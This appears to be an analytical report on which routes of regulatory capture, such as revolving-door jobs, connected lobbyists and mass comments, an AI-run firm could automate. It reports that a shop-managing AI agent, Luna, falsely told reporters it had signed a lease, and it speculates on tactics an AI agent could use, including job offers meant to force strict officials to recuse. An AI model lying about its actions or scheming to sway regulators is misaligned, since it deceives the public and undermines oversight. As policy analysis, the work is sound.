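# Which Forms of Regulatory Capture AI-Run Firms Could Automate, and Which Need Human Intermediaries

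## Regulatory capture, AI-run firms and a test for each channel

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Economists, political scientists and lawyers have studied it for more than half a century, mostly in the United States. The companies they studied had people in every important role: executives who dined with officials, lobbyists who had once worked beside them, and lawyers who wrote to agencies about proposed rules. In a few businesses, an AI agent now makes most of the daily decisions. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as email and a payment card. A business run this way could do some of the work of influencing officials itself but would have to pay people to do the rest. Which work it could do itself depends on the capture channel, the route by which a firm influences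 officials, such as a job offer, a campaign contribution, a drafted bill or a lawsuit.

### What counts as capture

The modern theory of regulatory capture starts with *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, a 1971 article by George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. The state can do things for an industry that it cannot do alone: pay it subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Politicians need votes and money. A compact industry with a great deal at stake has reason to organize and supply both, while millions of consumers who each lose a few dollars do not. In one test, Stigler compared the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railroads hauled freight over longer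 distances and so had less to fear from trucks.

Later writers widened the idea. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review distinguished a narrow sense, in which a regulated monopoly comes to manipulate the agency that is supposed to control it, from a broad one. The broad sense, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, includes every way that special interests influence state action in any form. It therefore includes cases that hardly anyone would call capture, such as a hospital association persuading a ministry to correct an arithmetical error in a fee schedule.

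Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), set a stricter standard, under which capture means that regulation, as written or as applied, consistently or repeatedly serves the industry instead of the public because of the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture must therefore give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry sought the move and acted in ways that could plausibly have caused it. This rules out the common inference that an industry must have brought about any rule that suits it, since the rule may be a good one or the agency may have made an honest mistake. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, from strong capture, where the public would be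 better off with no regulation.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts the definition into two conditions: the policy outcome goes against the public interest, and industry influence produced it. The first condition separates capture from ordinary lobbying, such as when a company persuades an agency to write a better rule. If an agency writes a bad rule without industry influence, that is a failure but not capture. Some industry participation is desirable, since companies often know things about their products that regulators need to know.

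The first condition is hard to establish. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation ought to achieve, they named 14 distinct goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but beyond that the experts diverged, naming goals such as innovation, community empowerment and legal certainty. If specialists in one field cannot agree on what the public interest is, any study that claims a policy departs from it will be open to dispute. Most research on particular channels therefore shows only that a channel changes what officials do. This is evidence of influence, but it leaves open whether the change was bad.

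Much of this activity takes place around a US procedure called notice and comment. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to issue a binding rule normally publishes a proposal and invites written comments, often for 30 or 60 days. Anyone may comment, including companies. The agency must consider the comments, answer the significant points and explain its final rule, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a serious objection. In principle, one well-documented objection outweighs thousands of letters of support, because comments are not counted as votes. This favors whoever can produce good technical argument at length. Congress follows no such procedure for its own bills, so channels that run through legislators work differently.

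### A shop with an AI manager

An AI-run firm is a company in which AI agents make the day-to-day decisions, though people may own or represent it. Companies can be AI-run to different degrees, from the many ordinary companies that let AI draft their letters to a hypothetical company with no people at all. Andon Market, a boutique that opened in San Francisco in April 2026, is between these extremes, and reporters have described it in enough detail to show where it falls.

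Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI systems behave in the real world, signed a three-year lease on the premises. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, the company then gave an agent named Luna a $100,000 budget, a company payment card, internet access and instructions to run a shop there profitably. Luna at first ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from December 2026, shows the checkout screen identifying Luna as Claude Fable 5.2.

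Luna designed the brand, chose the stock and set the prices and opening hours. NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* adds that Luna haggled with suppliers and arranged the internet connection, the trash collection and the security system. It also wrote the job advertisements, interviewed about 20 people by video call with its own camera off, and hired two of them. When stills from a security camera showed an employee using a phone during a quiet hour, Luna tightened the rules in the staff handbook.

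People do the rest of the work, which is considerable. Staff at Andon Labs opened the bank and email accounts and approve significant purchases. A person had to sign the lease because the landlord's paperwork needed a handwritten signature and a notary, though Luna falsely told NBC News by email that it had signed the lease itself. The two employees, who are legally employed by Andon Labs, water the plants, handle the inventory and greet customers. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's blog, Luna says it makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and consults "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. That account deserves only moderate weight, given Luna's false claim about the lease.

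The first dismissal at Andon Labs' shop, in August 2026, suggests that people still help make its personnel decisions, although co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that the company's shops and cafés have no human "decision-makers". One worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Stan reports that Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months, but took no contractual step until people at Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended parting ways, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The shop is therefore less AI-run in its personnel decisions than in its pricing and purchasing. It had not yet made a profit.

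Andon Labs' businesses have already dealt with regulators. Petersson told Lichtenberg that a café in Sweden passed an inspection by the labor authorities, and said city regulators are one of the things that make a café or a shop messier to automate than a vending machine. But passing an inspection is compliance, and a single boutique has little reason to try to change the rules. Larger and more fully AI-run companies may follow. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a Delaware draft that would let AI agents serve as the legally recognized managers of companies, and Argentina has its own proposal.

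AI-run firms complicate the evidence of intent that Carpenter and Moss ask for. Suppose an owner tells an agent to maximize profit, and the agent works out that the cheapest way to do it is to weaken a safety rule the owner never thought about. Concluding that no one intended the result, and that capture therefore did not occur, seems too generous to the owner, who chose the goal and collects the gains. It is better to look for intent in the agent's planning. Its instructions and stored reasoning can show what it was trying to do, much as memos and minutes do for a human-run company, and they may well be more complete. It is unclear whether an outsider could ever obtain them.

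### Two maps of capture in AI policy

Researchers have made two systematic attempts to list the channels of capture in a single field, both in AI policy. The field is a natural choice because the AI industry has rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulators, and concentrated resources, all of which *Law Proofing the Future* names as conditions that favor capture.

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts because most information about industry influence is not public. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one with a group, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, most of them in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each interviewee a table of influence mechanisms and asked what was missing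 and which mechanisms mattered most in AI policy at the time. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

| Channel | Interviews naming it (of 17) | What the experts described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warnings that regulation would lose a race with China; company safety policies offered as a template for law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, panels, trade associations |
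| Academic capture | 10 | Company funding of laboratories; researchers' need for company computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Silence about training data; selected examples of responsible use |
| Status | 7 | Deference to technical insiders and well-known executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored content, jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money, speaking invitations |
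| Information overload | 1 | A large volume of industry comments to a standards agency |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delay of the work of standards bodies |

The counts show how many experts thought a channel important, not how far it moved policy, and the table the interviewer supplied may have prompted some of the answers. The date also matters because in early 2024 the United States, Britain and the European Union were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. Companies there therefore had few rules to obstruct and few former enforcers to hire. The experts disagreed about whether the revolving door, the movement of people between regulatory agencies and the firms they regulate, was a serious problem yet, and several expected it to become one once rules existed. Most of them did not think US AI policy was captured. They worried about weak regulation or none, which is close to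 the reverse of Stigler's account, in which incumbents welcome strict rules to keep rivals out.

The list mixes tasks that an AI-run firm could automate with tasks that depend on personal standing or relationships. Agenda-setting, the most cited channel, consists partly of framing and argument, which software can produce, and partly of being someone officials listen to. The experts described advocacy as largely social. One said that officials feel they "kind of have to meet with" lobbyists because a refusal looks like a snub, and another attributed one company's influence to an executive who was extroverted and personable and had many relationships. Information overload, perhaps the channel that cheap text helps most, came up in only one interview. The interviews took place before much of the fall in the price of text, so the low count is weak evidence about what the channel could do now.

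Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used news coverage instead. They developed a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as officials who own stakes in the companies they regulate), market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then applied it to 100 articles. Twenty-five were a random sample from a collection the researchers had assembled. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of four events: the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two members of the team labeled each article separately and resolved disagreements by discussion. The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and the most common categories were influence over public debate and evasion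 of the law.

Before discussion, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and for 35 they had no mechanism in common. The results also varied greatly with the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but 3% of the Reuters sample, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%. Such a count reflects what journalists report and what researchers save, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Some of the 249 instances are also not capture on the stricter definition. A company that ignores a privacy law, for example, has broken a rule without influencing it, unless the regulator gets used to overlooking violations.

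The taxonomy is still useful as a checklist, and the news coverage showed how often companies contest what existing law means, which the interviews mostly missed. But both studies describe companies run by people in one industry. An AI-run firm need not sell AI. It could run trucks, process food or write insurance, and its regulators would then be the ones for that industry.

### Obeying the law while shaping it

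In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should build AI agents to refuse illegal orders, so that they don't become what the paper calls AI henchmen, and that the law should place duties on the agents themselves. The proposal would deal with bribery and forged comments, but it would do much less about capture in general, because most capture channels are legal. In the United States a company may hire a former official, fund a study, file a thousand pages of technical comments and sue the agency that rejects them, and the Constitution protects much of this as speech and petition. An agent could obey every law while using permitted means to change those laws. A law-following agent has an added reason to do so, since it cannot get around an expensive rule by breaking it.

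*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) raises a broader concern, arguing that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they depend on people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over the work, that dependence weakens, and so does the pressure to keep people content. Losses of human influence in one area can then lead to losses in another, because economic power shapes political decisions. The argument is theoretical, with little direct evidence so far, and regulatory capture is only one of the routes it covers. But it shows why it matters whether capture needs human intermediaries. When influencing a regulator takes a lobbyist, a lawyer and an expert witness, at least three people know about the effort and any of them can refuse to take part, a check that disappears if software can do all the work.

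### Four questions for each channel

The test for each channel is whether an AI-run firm could operate it alone, which can mostly be determined by answering four questions.

One test for each channel is which of its inputs is scarce. The inputs include money, text, technical knowledge, acquaintance and credibility. AI lowers the cost of cognitive labor, which means reading, analysis, writing and planning. It does not obviously lower the cost of relationship capital, which is the trust, acquaintance and access that a particular person has built up with officials. Most channels need some of both, and the scarcer one limits what a firm can achieve. For example, an excellent brief has no effect if no one with authority reads it, even if it cost nothing to write.

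One test for each channel is whether a human must perform the act, by law or in practice. At Andon Market, the law required a human to sign the lease, while a person had to stock the shelves only because Luna has no hands. Legal requirements are usually clear and stay in place until someone amends them, but practical ones can be weaker than they seem. Several applicants for the shop jobs were uneasy about an interviewer with no face, and Luna still filled both positions.

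One test for a channel is whether its effect grows with volume. If each additional letter or study adds a little influence, a firm that can produce them at almost no cost has an advantage. The firm gains very little if officials count a thousand similar letters as one, or if its opponents can automate their letters too. Dinners cannot be scaled up like this because each official has a limited number of evenings.

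An AI-run firm may be able to hire the human it lacks. Luna found its two employees through an online job posting, and lobbyists, lawyers and consultants also sell their services openly. Where such a market exists, needing a human raises the firm's costs but doesn't close the channel. Hiring also brings in someone who could object, though how often such people would do so is uncertain. Andon Market offers only one anecdote. The artist who painted its mural did not know at first that the client was an AI system, and finished the job but told NBC News that the whole experience was demoralizing.

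## Future jobs for regulators

A common worry about the revolving door is that officials go easy on firms they would like to work for. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, explain this worry using the pay of US patent examiners. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 a year, while the law firms whose applications the examiner approves or rejects pay new patent attorneys as much as $160,000. No one has to propose a deal, because the official may prefer not to annoy someone who could soon read their job application.

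### When leniency pays

For an official who thinks only about money, leniency pays when

added chance of the job × present value of the pay gain > chance of detection × cost of detection.

Suppose an official earning $150,000 hopes to leave in two years for a job that pays $250,000, and to stay in it for five years. At a 5% discount rate, the extra $100,000 a year is worth about $390,000 today. If leniency raises the chance of getting the job by 10 percentage points, leniency is worth about $39,000 to the official. If the agency has a 2% chance of finding out, and discovery would cost the official $500,000 in pay, pension and reputation, the expected penalty is $10,000, so leniency pays. It stops paying if it adds only 2 points to the chance of getting the job, or if the chance of detection rises to 8%. These invented numbers leave out conscience, which must outweigh everything else for many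 officials.

Brezis and Weiss (1997) point out in *Conscientious regulation and post-regulatory employment restrictions* that a firm gains from offering officials unusually well-paid jobs only if the profits from lax regulation exceed the extra wages.

Officials seem to value their outside options. *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examined the records of 22 million federal employees from 2004 to 2021. Staff paid above a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021, may not contact their former agency on behalf of others for a year after leaving. In 33 agencies, suspiciously many employees earned just under the threshold, giving up about $6,400 in pay to stay there. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, was exempt from the rule until 2013, and the clustering appeared there only from 2014. Once the rule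 applied, SEC attorneys above the threshold, whose outside prospects had worsened, increased their enforcement. Agencies with this clustering also impose fewer rules and less paperwork, but they differ from others in many ways, so the change at the SEC is better evidence.

### Why the same prospect can make officials tougher

Leniency can also reduce an official's chance of a later job, in which case it costs her money even if nobody notices it. *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che, 1995) gives two reasons why a revolving door might improve a regulator's work. The effort she makes to qualify for industry jobs may also make her a better regulator, and she may regulate more aggressively to show firms how capable she is. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants people who can win difficult cases, and a government lawyer can hardly show that ability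 by settling for little money.

In *Behind the Revolving Door*, Salant (1995) also defended the practice, on somewhat different grounds. In his model, a public utility has little incentive to invest when its managers and regulators serve fixed terms that end together. Staggered terms and a revolving door can improve the utility's performance, because each side can respond to what the other did earlier. Later writers have taken from Salant a prediction that regulators will enforce aggressively to signal competence, but his paper is mainly about investment.

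Which prediction holds should depend on why firms hire former officials. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) explain that an official whom firms want for technical knowledge has reason to enforce hard, while one whom they want for influence over former colleagues has reason to curry favor. An AI-run firm can read every rule, decision and brief that an agency has published, so it should need a former official's technical knowledge less than a human-run firm does. It would still lack some unwritten knowledge of how the agency works and the official's contacts, though the market value of those contacts is a separate question. If many employers came to value technical knowledge less relative to contacts, officials would have less reason to be tough and more reason to be agreeable. This is an inference from Che's theory, and no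 one has tested it.

### Evidence from patents, securities and banking

The best evidence for leniency comes from patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann studied just over a million applications decided between 2001 and 2015 and found that examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the law firms that later hired them. The patent office assigns applications within each technical unit more or less at random, so examiners cannot pick out easy cases from firms they like. The data also allowed comparisons of the same examiner's decisions across firms.

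Several further results suggest that the pattern reflects favoritism, rather than examiners simply admiring a firm's work and then applying to join it. Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, with grant rates 6.2% to 11% higher, and to firms near the universities they had attended, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference for firms near their old universities. The leniency toward future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private job growth and 7.4 points in weak years, when there were fewer jobs to hope for. The patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that examiners were approving weaker applications.

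The SEC evidence mostly supports the toughness theory. deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. Lawyers who later joined firms specializing in SEC defense had been tougher on all three. Those who left for a firm at the 75th percentile of specialization had collected 28% more in damages than those who left for a firm at the median. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to lead to a criminal prosecution and 7.4% more likely to name the chief executive. But on some measures, enforcement was weaker among lawyers based in Washington and among those who joined firms with many former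 SEC staff.

The SEC study covers only cases that the agency had already decided to bring. A lawyer who wanted to help a future employer might do better to quietly let an investigation end without charges, and the SEC does not release data on such investigations. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of this in cases with heavy press coverage, which are harder to drop, and found none, which is only slightly reassuring.

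Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 35,000 online résumés of people who had worked for US banking regulators. More regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was intense, whereas fewer should have moved if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. Lucca and colleagues read this as support for what they call regulatory schooling, in which regulators learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge. An important difference from Che's theory is that regulators who profit from complexity may favor needlessly complex rules. This test is the weakest of the three, because the résumés do not link anyone's decisions to their next employer, and banks under pressure may hire more former regulators simply because they need help. Lucca and colleagues themselves call the test somewhat naive.

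These findings can be reconciled. The SEC study compares lawyers with one another, while the patent study compares how one examiner treated different firms, and an official can be demanding in general but generous to a particular firm. There is some sign of this in the patent data. Patents granted by examiners who later left for law firms received 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues, except where a future or likely employer had filed the application. The jobs also differ, since examiners make many low-profile decisions with little real supervision, whereas a trial lawyer's work is public and advertises their skill. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), a scholarly overview, likewise finds that assessments of the revolving door vary by agency. An AI-run firm should therefore expect to gain more from this channel where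 officials make frequent, discretionary and obscure decisions about it, such as permits or inspections, than where they fight it in open court.

### What an AI-run firm could offer

A firm with no human staff can't offer regulators the usual reward of a senior position with colleagues and career prospects, but it can still offer money in several forms. No one seems to have studied job offers from AI-run firms to regulators, so the following is inference from how such firms and jobs work.

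A consulting contract would be the simplest job for an AI-run firm to offer a regulator. An agent could draft it, send it for signature and make the payments, much as Luna recruited the staff of its shop. The official could do real work, such as explaining to the firm's agents the concerns that agency staff never write down, but if there were little work, the contract would look like a payoff. A seat on the board, or a post as the representative that company law requires, would carry a title and a steadier income, but a firm has few such positions. Equity is more troubling because its value may depend on the rules the official is applying. However, shares in a young private company are hard to value and harder to sell, so a cautious official would treat them as worth a fraction of their nominal value.

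The most promising route for an AI-run firm is a job with another employer. In the patent data, the employers that hired examiners most often were all law firms. The cover sheet on the patent office's letters names the law firm and the examiner but has no space for the inventor's employer. The leniency went to the law firm's applications, so its clients benefited without hiring anybody and probably without knowing about it. An AI-run firm could seek this benefit deliberately. The patent office publishes a register of licensed practitioners and their employers, and most of its decisions are public, so an AI agent could repeat much of Tabakovic and Wollmann's matching and hire whichever law firm does best. The AI-run firm would promise nothing to any official. Lobbying firms may offer similar opportunities, since Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that federal staff who had held down their pay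 were especially likely to become lobbyists if they left.

### Whether an official would believe the promise

Rewarding leniency itself is harder, because the firm cannot promise the job in writing. A written exchange of leniency for a job is a bribe, so the official has to do the favor first and trust the firm to hire them later.

*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models how such trust can arise. One long-lived firm deals with a series of officials, each of whom serves briefly. An official sometimes finds evidence that the firm's product is unsafe, and can sometimes hide it. Later officials can see whether the firm gave a well-paid job to the last official who reported nothing. If the firm ever fails to provide that job, later officials stop hiding evidence, so the firm keeps providing jobs to secure their cooperation. A secret bribe cannot build the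 same trust, because the next official never learns whether the firm paid it.

The promise is believable only if the firm cares enough about future dealings. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit in the next round, c the official's cost of hiding evidence, q the chance that the product is unsafe, η the chance that the evidence is impossible to hide, and G the firm's gain from approval. Capture becomes possible when

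δ ≥ c / (q(1 − η)G + qηc).

With the values that De Chiara and Schwarz use for illustration (c = 0.5, q = 0.5, η = 0.8 and G = 20), the threshold for δ is about 0.23, which an established company would easily exceed but a fragile one might not. Suppose an AI-run firm has a 50% chance of surviving each year and discounts next year's profits by a further 5%, so that δ is 0.475. If it deals with the agency every year, its promise is still believable. If it does so every second year, δ must be squared, which gives just under 0.23, and the promise is no longer believable. Including survival in δ is an extension of the model, and the survival rate is invented, but promises are clearly less believable from short-lived firms that rarely deal with their regulator.

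A new firm also lacks precedents, which real officials look for. The officials in the model start out expecting the firm to pay. A new firm could create precedents by hiring several former officials on generous terms before it needed any favors, but this would be expensive and would work only if serving officials noticed.

An official who does an AI-run firm a favor today in return for a later job would be relying on some later model to honor an unwritten understanding. Andon Market's manager had changed from one AI model to another within about eight months of opening, and Luna lost track of an attendance policy it had written itself. Human executives leave too, but the colleagues who remain usually know the custom of rewarding such favors. An AI-run firm could record the custom in its agent's memory, where it might be followed more faithfully than any human custom, but the record would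 be evidence of a bribe.

Logs create a similar risk even without such an entry. An agent's stored reasoning about whom to hire might give a prosecutor evidence that a human executive would never have written down. The official cannot know whether anyone will read those logs, and would probably assume that detection is more likely than with a human employer. An unspoken promise of a job therefore looks much weaker from a young AI-run firm than from an old law firm. One law firm in the patent data, Finnegan Henderson, had hired 48 examiners. An AI-run firm that wants to influence officials this way will probably do better as a client of such a law firm than by imitating one.

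### How US law treats the offer

The U.S. Code's *Bribery of public officials and witnesses* (18 U.S.C. § 201) makes it a crime to corruptly give, offer or promise anything of value to a federal official, directly or indirectly, to influence an official act. The maximum sentence is 15 years. A lesser offense, the illegal gratuity, carries up to two years and covers rewards given "for or because of" an official act, including those given to a former official. Unlike a gratuity, bribery requires an actual or intended exchange, which prosecutors can prove from a pattern of payments and official acts, according to the Department of Justice's *Particular Elements*. Prosecutors have treated a future job as a thing of value. A 1987 Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court concerned an official convicted under the gratuity law over lucrative offers of future employment and unsecured loans.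 The word "indirectly" should also cover a client that arranges a job for an official at its law firm.

The statute has much less effect on an unspoken expectation. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that their results do not imply explicit agreements, since tacit understandings or social norms would produce the same patterns in the data. A pattern across thousands of decisions can show bias in the agency without proving that any one examiner committed a crime.

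If an AI agent offered an official a job on its own initiative, prosecutors would have to pursue the firm or the people behind it. Section 201 applies to "whoever" makes a corrupt offer, but a court cannot imprison a program. The case would be fairly ordinary if the owner told the agent to win officials over with jobs, or knew about the offers and let them continue. If the owner set only a profit target and the agent devised the offer, corrupt intent would be harder to prove, because US courts normally look for a company's intent in the minds of its human employees and agents. It is unsettled whether they would accept a program's stored reasoning instead. The official could still be prosecuted, because seeking or accepting a bribe is a separate offense under the same section and does not depend on who or what made the offer.

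Section 207, the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*, mainly limits what former officials may do in a new job, not whether they may take it. Former executive-branch staff may never contact the government on someone else's behalf about a specific case in which they were personally and substantially involved. For cases that were only under their responsibility in their last year, the ban lasts two years. Senior staff may not lobby their old agency on any matter for one year. Outside trade and treaty negotiations, these rules generally let former officials advise in private. When Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the agency for a year, but POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* noted that he might still give valuable advice "behind-the-scenes". This would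 suit an AI-run firm, because the former official could explain privately how the agency thinks and the firm's agents could write the letters. The arrangement would probably break the law if a letter used the former official's name to influence the agency.

Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* describes how Section 208 requires officials, while still in office, to stay out of matters that would affect the finances of an organization with which they are negotiating a job. An open job offer can therefore backfire, because an official who shows interest must stop handling the firm's case. An AI agent could exploit this by sending attractive offers, at almost no cost, to an agency's strictest officials so that any who showed interest would have to step aside. This tactic is speculative, and an official can avoid having to step aside by promptly declining the offer.

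According to a model that Kalmenovitz and colleagues fitted to their data, extending the one-year ban on contact to two years would reduce leniency by only 0.5%, partly because staff can keep their pay below the ban's threshold. In the same model, doubling the chance that an agency catches and reprimands lenient officials would halve leniency but shrink the supply of people willing to work for the government by 4.1%. De Chiara and Schwarz prefer a ban that applies only to officials who reported nothing against the firm, so that strict officials could still take jobs with it. Such a ban would also have to cover the firm's outside lawyers and lobbyists, or an AI-run firm could avoid it by never hiring anyone directly.

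## Personal access: connected lobbyists and social ties

A former official who joins a lobbying firm no longer makes decisions but still knows the people who do, and clients pay well for that. Between 1998 and 2008, lobbyists with federal government experience brought in 56% of the revenue of US lobbying firms, according to research quoted in Conversable Economist's *Why Lobbyists Get Paid* (2012). An AI-run firm would need these lobbyists if clients are paying for their acquaintance with officials, but if clients are paying for knowledge, the firm's own agents could supply most of it.

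### What a connected lobbyist sells

At the most basic level, a connected lobbyist sells access to officials. Officials get far more meeting requests than they can accept, and they tend to answer people they know. A lobbyist who spent years in an official's office also has a good idea of what that official will accept, and can steer the client away from requests the official would reject.

Connected lobbyists also have their reputations at stake, since anyone who misleads an official today may need the same official's help next month. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) quotes a 2006 speech by John Boehner, later Speaker of the House of Representatives, who said that many of the lobbyists who came to legislators' offices were "complete mysteries to us" and that only long personal relationships let legislators tell the honest ones from the rest.

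### When the senator leaves office

High pay alone doesn't show that lobbyists' contacts matter, because able and knowledgeable staff might earn just as much without them. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the value of contacts from that of expertise by studying lobbyists whose former boss left Congress. The day after a senator leaves, a lobbyist who once worked for that senator knows as much about tax law and Senate procedure as before, but has lost a contact in office. US law requires lobbyists to disclose what clients pay them, so the researchers could compare each lobbyist's revenue before and after the departure.

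*The Power of K Street*, by Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, finds that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost an average of 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. For the median former staffer, this was about $182,000 a year. The drop was immediate and lasted at least three years. Connections to senators were worth more than connections to House members, and within each chamber, connections to senior politicians were worth more than connections to junior ones. Former staff were also more likely to quit lobbying after their old boss left. One rival explanation is that weak staff tend to work for weak politicians, so both were already in decline, but that would produce a gradual fall in revenue rather than a sudden one.

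The other 76% reflects contacts as well as expertise, because former Senate staff also know other senators, committee staff and people in the agencies, and they keep those contacts when one senator leaves. The 24% is therefore probably a low estimate of what all their contacts are worth. But some of the 24% reflects lost knowledge rather than lost access. Knowing how a particular senator thinks about farm subsidies is worth little once the senator has retired, and an AI agent could work out some of this from votes, speeches and letters. The study design cannot separate the value of that knowledge from the value of the senator's willingness to take the lobbyist's calls.

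The study also does not show that clients got the policies they wanted. Draca (2012), in *The revolving door*, says that it offers no direct evidence of this, though he thinks clients must believe they are getting them. Bombardini and Trebbi (2019), in *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, explain that such success is hard to measure because a firm may want one clause in a long rule, or may want to stop a proposal, in which case success means no change in policy.

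The revenue figures give a rough idea of how much a lobbyist risks by deceiving an official. Suppose that losing a senator's trust costs as much as losing the senator, or $182,000 a year for three years. At a 5% discount rate, the loss is worth about $496,000 today. If the senator has a one-in-four chance of discovering the deception, the lobbyist must gain more than $124,000 from it to come out ahead. This is only an illustration, since revenue is not take-home pay and a deceived senator might also warn others. A new AI agent has no such income to lose, although its firm may have other things at stake.

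### Whether lobbyists follow people or issues

Bertrand and colleagues studied the same question using records of about 37,000 lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. They treated a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaign. The median donation was only $500, and they argue that such gifts mostly reflect existing relationships. But the measure misses many close ties. Of 127 lobbyists with relatives in Congress, only 38.6% had donated to them, and the measure picked up about 40% of the staff connections that Blanes i Vidal and colleagues used.

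Lobbyists tend to work on the issues their contacts' committees handle. Contacts may lead lobbyists to issues, or lobbyists who know an issue may seek out the relevant politicians. To distinguish these explanations, Bertrand and colleagues looked at legislators who changed committees. If a legislator moves from a health committee to a defense committee, a lobbyist who sells knowledge of health policy should stay with health, while one who sells access to the legislator should take up defense.

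Many lobbyists did follow the legislator to new issues. The overlap in new issues was 17% to 77% higher for connected lobbyist-legislator pairs than for others, with the lower figures coming from the strictest comparisons. Specialists followed less than other lobbyists, and there was no sign of following when the lobbyist and the legislator had ties to opposite parties.

Expertise still mattered. Among lobbyists connected to a given politician, about 26% of the specialists came from the opposite party, compared with about 17% of the nonspecialists. Bertrand and colleagues take this as a sign that politicians want information, because hearing from informed people with opposing biases makes it harder for either side to exaggerate. A simple trade of favors would not explain the difference.

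But clients paid a premium for connections more consistently than for expertise. A lobbying report, the filing that covers one client's spending over a few months, was worth 8% to 10% more if it listed someone with a relevant connection and 3% to 5% more if it listed a relevant specialist. When the researchers estimated the value of individual lobbyists, specialists earned no premium. Specialists also didn't earn more when spending on their issue boomed, because nonspecialists took on the extra work. Lobbyists with party ties did earn more when their party held power, and in 2005 Republican lobbyists brought in up to 30% more than Democratic ones.

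These results suggest that expertise was already fairly easy to obtain before AI made it cheaper. However, a "specialist" in this study is someone who concentrates on few issues, not necessarily someone who understands them deeply. The real experts may have been engineers or lawyers on the client's staff. An AI-run firm would save money by replacing them, but it would not gain access to officials by doing so.

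### Which parts of the job an agent can do

About 40% of the lobbyists in Bertrand and colleagues' data worked inside the company they represented. The study reports a common view that these people mostly watch Congress, flag anything that might affect the company, and call in outside lobbyists when necessary. An AI agent could do nearly all of this. It could read every bill, amendment and hearing transcript, write a briefing for each meeting, and prepare answers to objections a particular official has raised before.

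An agent could also choose which outside lobbyist to hire. As with law firms in the patent data, it could use public records and commercial directories to find someone whose former boss now sits on the relevant committee. It could also track retirements and committee changes, and switch lobbyists when the current one's contacts lose their value. Many former officials are easy to match with the offices they know, since the Center for Public Integrity found that 82% of the revolving-door lobbyists it identified had reported lobbying their old agency or office.

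Conversations between lobbyists and officials are harder to replace. An official may tell an old colleague in a corridor that a proposal will fail but that a narrower version could pass. Some access is physical. One lobbyist told the Center that he could take clients' families to parts of the Capitol where "ordinary mortals" cannot go. An AI agent can plan that visit, but a person has to lead it.

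### How regulators come to share an industry's views

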